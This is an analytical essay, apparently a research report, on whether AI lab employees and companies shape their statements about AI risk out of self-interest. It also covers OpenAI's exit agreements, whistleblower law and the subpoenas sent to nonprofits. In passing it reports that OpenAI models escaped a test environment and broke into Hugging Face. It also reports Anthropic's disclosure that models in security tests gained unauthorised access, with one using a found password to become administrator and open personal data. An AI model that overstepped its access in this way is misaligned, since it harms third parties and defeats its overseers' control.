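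In both exchanges Amodei was correcting a claim about what he wanted. He knows that better than anyone, but listeners have to take his word for it. Huang had an interest too, because Anthropic was campaigning to limit exports of the chips Nvidia sells.

In October 2024, while still at Meta, Yann LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." People who suspect his motives can point to Meta's interest in avoiding restrictions on the models it gave away. But LeCun also has a technical reason. He thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a dangerous system would need. Other scientists can examine that reason regardless of his financial ties to Meta.

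Critics also attribute staff replies to loyalty, recruitment or public relations. Recruitment is a subtler motive than the share price because it can reward alarming answers as well as reassuring ones. A lab that wants to hire researchers who worry about extinction benefits from sounding worried, and Anthropic hires many such people. Anthropic staff's candour about the danger may therefore help the company recruit even where it hurts sales. The staff may still be sincere, but their statements are weaker evidence than similar ones from employees of a company that prefers to hire optimists.

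### The July letter and what surveys add

A handful of people chose to speak in the Coxon episode, but many more signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, soon after two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Nolan reports more than 1,300 and mentions senior researchers at Meta.

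Even by the higher count, the signers were a minority of employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed in November, so if every signer had worked there, they would have made up about a quarter of the staff. They came from several companies, most of them larger than Anthropic, so the true share must be much smaller. The other employees may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or agreed but preferred not to sign.

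The letter refutes the simplest version of the charge, that owning shares makes staff deny there is a problem. It is weaker evidence that the signers acted against their own interests. They asked for tools that a government might use later, under rules that would also bind their competitors, and a slowdown that applies to everyone leaves the leading companies ahead. Because founders signed too, a junior engineer at Anthropic risked little by signing and might even have felt some pressure to do so.

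Surveys reach people who would not sign a letter. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, but at 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. These answers are not very reliable, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but the survey question had no deadline, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. Hubinger is much more worried than the typical researcher in that survey, although he has a far larger financial stake in AI than most of them did.

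Finding out whether employers shape opinion requires asking people in industry and in universities the same question. The Pew Research Center did this in a survey of 1,013 US AI experts, published in April 2025. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40% of those at private companies.

That gap of some 20 percentage points is consistent with self-interest. It could also be a selection effect, since people who distrust AI companies are less likely to work for one, or reflect knowledge, since employees see how careful their colleagues are. Academics have interests too, because they compete with companies for students and computing power. The question was also about trust in companies, and an employee can trust her own employer and still think that AI may kill everyone, which is roughly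 what Hubinger wrote.

### What people say after they leave

Former employees no longer need to please the company, though they may still own its shares. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. Lichtenberg puts Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton said he had changed his mind because AI had improved. This explanation and his wish to speak freely fit mild self-censorship better than a belief distorted by his salary.

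Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, so his criticism of OpenAI also helped his next employer. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team wrote in a February 2026 letter that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Outsiders can't check an accusation that names no decision or incident. Coxon described the pressure more specifically, but he too said he had yet to see its effects at Anthropic.

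LeCun is a useful comparison because he kept dismissing the risk of extinction after he quit Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own AI company. But he became franker about Meta. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that the company had fudged some of the published test results for its Llama 4 models. So his job seems to have affected what he said about his employer's products, with no visible effect on his opinion about extinction. The comparison isn't perfect, because he owns an AI start-up and still has something to lose from strict regulation.

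The resignations that make the news are a poor guide to what former staff think in general. An engineer who leaves for a better salary and thinks her old lab was careful enough has no reason to write about it publicly. The publicized resignations are good evidence that some well-informed people are seriously worried, but they can't reliably show how many.

### What large companies put in writing

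Lawyers check a company's annual report, unlike the posts that employees write themselves. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and from 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model coded each relevant passage against a list of 24 risks from AI, and people checked the classifications. The team counted any public statement that recognised a risk, even if the company didn't say what it was doing about it.

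Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Thirteen of the 100, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Alibaba, make general-purpose models. Eleven of these developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. None of the 100 companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, in which developers race at the expense of safety. Coxon resigned over this risk, and a separate panel of 272 experts had placed it among the five most severe.

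Across all 24 risks, the experts' severity ratings had no clear relation to how often companies acknowledged each risk (correlation −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

In these documents, the large listed developers talked about present harms rather than distant catastrophes, contrary to the theory that labs talk about distant catastrophes to avoid discussing present harms. An obvious reason is that discrimination is already illegal in many countries and people sue over it, whereas no company has yet had to pay damages because its model's goals were wrong. That would be a kind of self-interest, but one that comes from legal departments and has little to do with what engineers believe. Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction while running Google's main AI lab, so a company's formal documents can be a poor guide to what its leading scientists think.

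Saeri and colleagues' sample omits Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs at the centre of the dispute, because they chose companies by stock market value in December 2025, when both labs were private. They collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before that summer's incidents. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders are among the companies in the sample. The team says that none of these funders influenced the results, which are in any case unflattering to large companies.

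Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors section of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Length is a poor measure of candour, since the second-longest section in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that does not face accusations of endangering humanity. Anthropic's specific admissions are better evidence. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

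The company also told investors in its prospectus that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Coxon, who had no part in the prospectus, made a similar complaint. According to Nolan, Anthropic also acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". Mowshowitz found the prospectus too reassuring, but he thought Anthropic was also playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors, researchers and legislators roughly what it needed each of them to hear, though every statement may have been true.

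### Pledges, pauses and the training delay

Safety promises are easy to make until they start to restrict what a company can do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its safety index, in which seven outside reviewers grade AI companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

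The institute campaigns on AI risk and several of its reviewers are prominent advocates, so their grades are open to dispute. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safety controls. But anyone can compare the old and new wording of a commitment, so that part of the finding does not depend on the reviewers' opinions.

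Four companies whose leaders have different views of AI risk loosened the same kind of promise, which suggests that competition drove the change more than any new belief about the danger. The argument that a pause by one company would achieve nothing applied equally when the labs made their promises, though their leaders may sincerely believe it. These changes are better evidence that a lab's conduct follows its interests than anything its staff have posted.

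The pauses after the incidents of summer 2026 are harder to judge. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, but Huamani reports that the companies spoke of pausing some evaluations, which would be a much smaller sacrifice. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. If OpenAI did pause training, the pause was short.

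Anthropic's later delay is a clearer case. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said no incident had prompted the decision and smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

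That estimate is about the delay's safety benefit. The delay's cost to Anthropic bears on the company's sincerity, and it could be large even if the benefit is tiny. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $850 million a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, which is only a guess, selling it six weeks later would cost about $500 million. A company that cared only about profit would need a good reason to accept that, although favourable publicity and a better hearing in Washington might be enough. The delay also went beyond what Anthropic had promised investors. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

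### What companies and founders wrote in private

Lobbying documents should show whether labs privately resist the regulation they publicly ask for. On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the people evaluating models would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

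The draft still asked for regulation, and Amodei's preference for uniform federal rules was already public, so it did not completely reverse the company's position. But the plan he published six weeks after the leak moved towards what the critics wanted, going further than the draft on both blocking models and leaving state laws in place. Perhaps the draft was an opening bid that Anthropic thought Congress might pass, or perhaps the company asked for less when it thought only legislators were reading.

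The lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has made older documents public. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched with a public promise of openness, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk and others by email that someone unscrupulous could use openly published research to build an unsafe AI. He thought it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI itself published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed.

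Here the founders' private view of risk did differ from their public one, though only on one subject. They were more worried about openness than they let on, and one reason to keep quiet was that openness helped them hire.

Other documents in the case concern money and control. In a private journal from 2017, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wondered what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then turned it into a company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI says Musk's lawyers took the entries out of context. The entries are evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich while he was helping to decide what OpenAI should become, but they contain no sign that he privately thought AI was safer or more dangerous than he said.

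## Contracts, equity and retaliation against employees who speak

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI generally risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The company's own paperwork shows this, which makes the exit agreements the best-documented attempt by a frontier lab to keep its staff quiet.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI handled staff equity through a holding company. Under that company's incorporation papers, departing employees would lose their vested shares unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. A legal commentator points out in a forum post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, that employees had no other warning of what they would have to sign.

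The release that OpenAI then sent them went much further. It forbade signers to criticise the company for the rest of their lives and made them liable for any damages if they did. It also required them to keep its terms secret "now and forever". Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. The only payment the papers named in return was the equity signers had already earned.

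In two cases that Vox examined in a second article, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days, rather than 60, to sign their exit agreements. When one asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that "we're just doing things by the book". Another departing employee refused the first version and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel that person's shares and instead threatened to exclude them from future tender offers, which might have left them unable to sell.

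Secrecy made the agreements more effective. Current employees didn't know what they would have to sign, and outsiders couldn't tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had promised not to voice any. William Saunders, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024). The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one. Its list of possible signers included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and people who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments.

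### Kokotajlo's refusal and what Altman knew

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI, left in April 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and Mowshowitz puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo had already earned this equity, whereas Jacob Coxon's Anthropic shares had not vested. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.

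Piper broke the story on 17 May. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. The next day Altman apologised for a provision about "potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

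Vox's second article, on 22 May, reproduced documents that make this hard to accept. The incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, have three signatures, all Altman's. The papers let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and choose who could take part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it only about a month earlier. But he had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day rule in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret non-disparagement agreement.

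A chief executive may sign a long corporate document without reading it, so Altman's signatures prove that he approved the power to cancel shares, but not that he knew how his staff were using it. Kwon's signature is harder to explain this way, because the letter he signed was the threat. In a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he had an interest too.

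OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and said it would release former employees from it unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Some of its emails released people from particular clauses, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), objected that a company can change its intentions and that OpenAI's promise did not mention tender offers.

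By early June, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from its ban on criticizing the company. This is weak evidence that few were released, because others may not have been free to say so. One former employee said the release email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning that ban, and that they had to ask human resources for permission to talk about their release.

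### Standard template or deliberate gag

Someone who drafts employment agreements for a living argued to Mowshowitz that OpenAI had mostly followed standard practice, and that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause. But they also thought a seven-day deadline was highly unusual, and that it was unfair to turn a release of claims into a secret lifetime ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

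The need to protect trade secrets does little to explain the non-disparagement clauses, because staff had already signed confidentiality agreements that covered what they learned at work. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who now leads research at METR, made this point in a comment on the LessWrong post. A non-disparagement clause adds restrictions only on criticism based on public information, which contains no trade secrets.

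OpenAI told one departing employee that the rule was "true for everyone", which suggests that it was not singling out known critics. But the purpose of a non-disparagement clause is to stop criticism, and one that applies to everyone who leaves also silences the critics among them. A lawyer may have copied aggressive language from elsewhere in 2019 without thinking about AI risk. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says it noticed the problem in February 2024, yet documents from as late as 29 April contained the same kind of language. Nor would a copied template explain why OpenAI replied with a different threat when one departing employee brought in a lawyer. The most likely explanation is that, however the terms began, OpenAI kept them because they were useful.

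OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, and Barnes's legal advice was that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But someone with a week to decide and most of their savings at stake may not learn this before the deadline.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality terms in their contracts kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried the signers involved nothing illegal.

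The signers asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. Kokotajlo signed under his own name. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, although the company had already publicly apologised for its exit agreements.

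The following month *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

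The complaint about OpenAI had a firmer legal basis than the general charge of silencing. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In January 2024 the SEC had fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million over releases that kept clients from contacting the agency on their own initiative. No outcome of the complaint appears to be public, but the SEC doesn't normally confirm its investigations, so this is little evidence of whether the complaint was justified.

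### Terms at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The contract drafter who spoke to Mowshowitz said they expected Anthropic to use non-disparagement clauses too, and they were partly right. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had such agreements and that signers could not reveal them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had put the clauses in some severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said it had begun to remove them and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. An employee who refused to sign would lose only the severance payment on offer, so these terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's, but their secrecy misled outsiders in the same way.

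Meta has gone further than OpenAI by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta called the book false and defamatory, and persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting it because of the agreement she had signed when she left in 2017. The book is mainly about Facebook's politics and its dealings with China, so the case shows how a company can use such an agreement against a critic, but not how Meta treats warnings about AI.

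Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Musk's AI company, xAI, resigned in February 2025. He said the company had told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 model below some of OpenAI's, or lose his job. The post gave an opinion about a product rather than warning of a danger, and many employers would object to it.

Google DeepMind has used agreements that pay some British staff not to join a competitor for up to a year. These agreements restrict where people work, but not what they say. DeepMind is not publicly known to have exit terms like OpenAI's, but OpenAI's terms were also not publicly known until Piper's article.

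### Dismissals for leaks or for warnings

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak, The Information reported. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sharing a memo with board members after a security incident. He had written in the memo that the company's protection against foreign spies was badly inadequate. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him that without the memo he would have received another warning instead of losing his job. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

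Both sides agree that he shared a document, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had done the same without first alarming the board. If his account of what the company told him is accurate, it would not have. But his account is the only public evidence of that conversation, and records of how OpenAI punished similar leaks would be much more reliable.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. The timing is suspicious, but it would look the same if a colleague had happened to complain about her that month. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as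 part of a pattern, while conceding that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. Their claim that the firing sends a message to everyone still at the company is more convincing, because it can discourage employees from speaking up even if OpenAI's stated reason is true.

### What the law protects in December 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for these cases. It forbids contracts and policies that prevent staff from making the disclosures it protects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Any employee may report a breach of the law, including a lab's failure to follow its own published safety framework or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address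 the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger when no law has been broken.

The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees will struggle to judge whether a new and uncertain risk meets that threshold, and may say nothing. As far as is known, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the break-in killed nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion of damage. If an engineer had foreseen the break-in, a warning about it would probably not have qualified unless OpenAI had also broken a rule.

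The law is also unclear about which employees it covers. Depending on the reading, it could protect everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although labs often use both to test models. The state can fine a company that retaliates up to $10,000 per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every seven seconds in the first nine months of 2026. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, because the employee can win damages and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

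SB 53 gives staff of the largest developers a useful internal channel. They can report anonymously, and the company must update them every month and tell its board about the reports every quarter. But outside the company, the law protects only reports to the authorities. It doesn't protect someone who writes an open letter or a thread on X, as many of the best-known critics did, and it might still allow contracts that ban only public criticism.

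New York law protects workers who report a serious danger to public health or safety, even if the activity causing it is legal. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The European Union's rules protect more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. But a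 disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, and most frontier lab researchers work in the United States or Britain.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still in committee in mid-2026. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators or Congress about a "substantial and specific" danger, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could still leave out some outside evaluators and people who report violations of state AI laws.

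In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The committee's announcement does not mention the amendment, and the bill had not yet become law.

| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
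|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Not law |
| People protected | Employees | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants, some relatives | Employees and contractors |
| Protected subjects | Breaches of law; catastrophic dangers, for some staff | Breaches of EU law | Federal violations; substantial and specific dangers |
| Protected recipients | Managers and authorities | Managers, authorities and sometimes the public | Managers, regulators and Congress |

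### Why self-censorship is hard to measure

Suppose 100 people leave a lab and two of them criticise it in public. An outsider can't tell from this alone whether only those two had criticisms or whether 40 did and 38 kept quiet.

If contracts had been the main thing keeping OpenAI's former staff quiet, many should have spoken up soon after the company released them from their non-disparagement agreements. Seven signed the "Right to Warn" letter within weeks, less than 2% of the 500 or more who might have signed an exit agreement. But most of those 500 may never have worked on anything dangerous, and OpenAI had not released them from their confidentiality obligations.

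Barnes's account suggests why ending the clause might change little. She recalled that the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. But she wrote that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms of labs beyond a few trusted people. She thought the main reasons included confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power to stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for their colleagues. She also mentioned that researchers like to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners, which is not the labs' fault.

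Anonymous surveys could help, but members of a small safety team may worry that their answers will identify them. Barnes favoured an idea from Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A lab would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of danger, and its employees could anonymously attach objections that everyone could read. If staff trusted the anonymity, a lack of objections would be better evidence than the silence of former employees.

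## Subpoenas, monitoring and blame directed at outside critics

Outside critics have no contract with a lab and own none of its shares, so a lab that wants to quiet them needs other means. Critics accuse OpenAI of using the courts for this in 2025, and of exploiting attacks on Sam Altman's home in 2026. Anthropic reportedly monitors activists. In all three cases the company had an ordinary reason to act, so the dispute is whether it went further than that reason required.

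### Why OpenAI was demanding documents

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it wanted to restructure its business as a more conventional for-profit company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a rival lab, had sued to stop it. In February 2025 he also offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion, and its board unanimously refused. OpenAI filed counterclaims against him in April (OpenAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), the company called the offer a "sham bid" meant to hinder its fundraising. In August OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined it.

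The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to find out who had worked with Musk. In an American federal lawsuit, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking the judge first, even to people who aren't part of the case. The recipient can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and then doesn't have to hand over the disputed documents unless the other side persuades the judge to order it. But recipients may panic if they don't know this, and they need a lawyer either way.

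At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to Field's report for The Verge, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025). Landymore cites the same count from NBC News. The seven were Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI also served three people individually: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

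Of the seven, only Encode seems to have filed anything in the lawsuit. It had submitted an amicus brief (an argument to the judge from someone outside the case) on whether stopping the restructuring would be in the public interest. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned alongside several of these groups, said that LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had filed no such brief. He said Delaware's attorney general had filed one, and joked that he expected her to be subpoenaed next. But a state's chief law officer is unlikely to be a front for Musk, so OpenAI had an innocent reason not to subpoena her.

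### What OpenAI asked for

Early press reports mentioned only questions about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin made the wider demands public in a post on 10 October 2025. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing all nine requests to Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

| Documents OpenAI requested from Encode | Limited to Musk, Meta, the Future of Life Institute or a bid for OpenAI? |
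|---|---|
| 1. Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2. Coordination with any of them on advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3. Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4. Donations or loans from Musk | Yes |
| 5. All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6. Everything about OpenAI's governance and structure | No |
| 7. Everything about SB 53 | No |
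| 8. Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9. Musk's offer, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes |

Six of the nine fit OpenAI's stated purpose, although some are loosely worded. Even the mention of the Future of Life Institute has a basis, since Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015.

The seventh request is much harder to explain. It covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentions Musk only as one example. Read literally, it would include a text message from Calvin to a legislator's aide about the wording of a clause. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI employees had probably spoken to Encode about it in confidence.

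OpenAI asked LASST, as well as Encode, about legislation. Field reports that the company wanted LASST's documents on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

Johnston said OpenAI had asked him for what was, "practically speaking", a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the subpoena demanded everything on OpenAI's governance and did not single out journalists. But the Midas Project had spent months talking to reporters and officials about that subject, so full compliance would have meant handing over those conversations. It would also have exposed confidential interviews with former employees for *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company that the group had helped to produce.

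### Did OpenAI only want to know about Musk?

Kwon said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, also described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 and OpenAI believed it had already found one group with hidden links to him. In July 2025 it complained to California's political ethics regulator that CANI had broken lobbying law and concealed ties to Musk, as Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports. CANI had supported a bill that could have hindered OpenAI's restructuring.

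For most of the other groups, OpenAI had easier ways to check whether Musk was funding them. Page said that Encode's brief already included information about who had funded it. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. The Midas Project's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year, and Johnston told Field that if Musk were paying, he would have to be "very thrifty about it". As a company in a lawsuit, OpenAI didn't have to take its critics' word for any of this, but it could have asked only for records of payments from Musk, which Calvin says he might have accepted as good faith.

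Page found it telling that the groups he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company searching for Musk's secret allies would also look among the restructuring's opponents. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have subpoenaed every critic. The Tech Oversight Project, which released *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, had not reported receiving a subpoena when Field wrote.

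The timing also fits both explanations. Calvin and Johnston received their subpoenas in August, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, but the judge also allowed OpenAI's counterclaims to proceed that month. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, after the governor signed the bill, so OpenAI can't have sent that one to influence the vote.

The breadth of the demands is better evidence, because OpenAI did not need a campaigner's messages about a state bill to search for Musk's money. Kwon replied that "all" is standard language and that lawyers on each side then negotiate a narrower request. But Calvin says Encode objected in writing and OpenAI never answered. Kwon recalls civil exchanges in which Encode's lawyer told OpenAI's that Encode did not have some documents and would not provide others. Neither man describes an offer by OpenAI to drop the request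 about SB 53.

Kwon also called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. The journalist Timothy Lee, who has covered similar cases for 20 years, wrote that he had never heard of a company behaving like this. Lee called the tactics "scorched-earth", which Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought was an exaggeration. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see why the groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

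OpenAI's lawyers also had reason to expect that the groups could refuse. In a 2010 ruling in a lawsuit about California's ban on same-sex marriage, the federal appeals court that covers the state held that the ban's supporters did not have to give the other side their internal campaign messages. Part of its reasoning was that forced disclosure can discourage people from campaigning together. The case differed in that Encode's messages to legislators were not internal, but it shows that courts already recognised the harm Calvin complained of.

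Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are always this aggressive and failed to supervise them. That would explain the breadth of the requests without a plan to frighten anyone. If so, Kwon could have apologised when the text came out, as Altman had over the exit contracts, but he defended the requests. His willingness to publish them suggests that he saw nothing wrong with them, which is some evidence against a deliberate plan to intimidate. It also means that a senior executive knowingly defended a demand for a small opponent's political correspondence.

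### Joshua Achiam's objection

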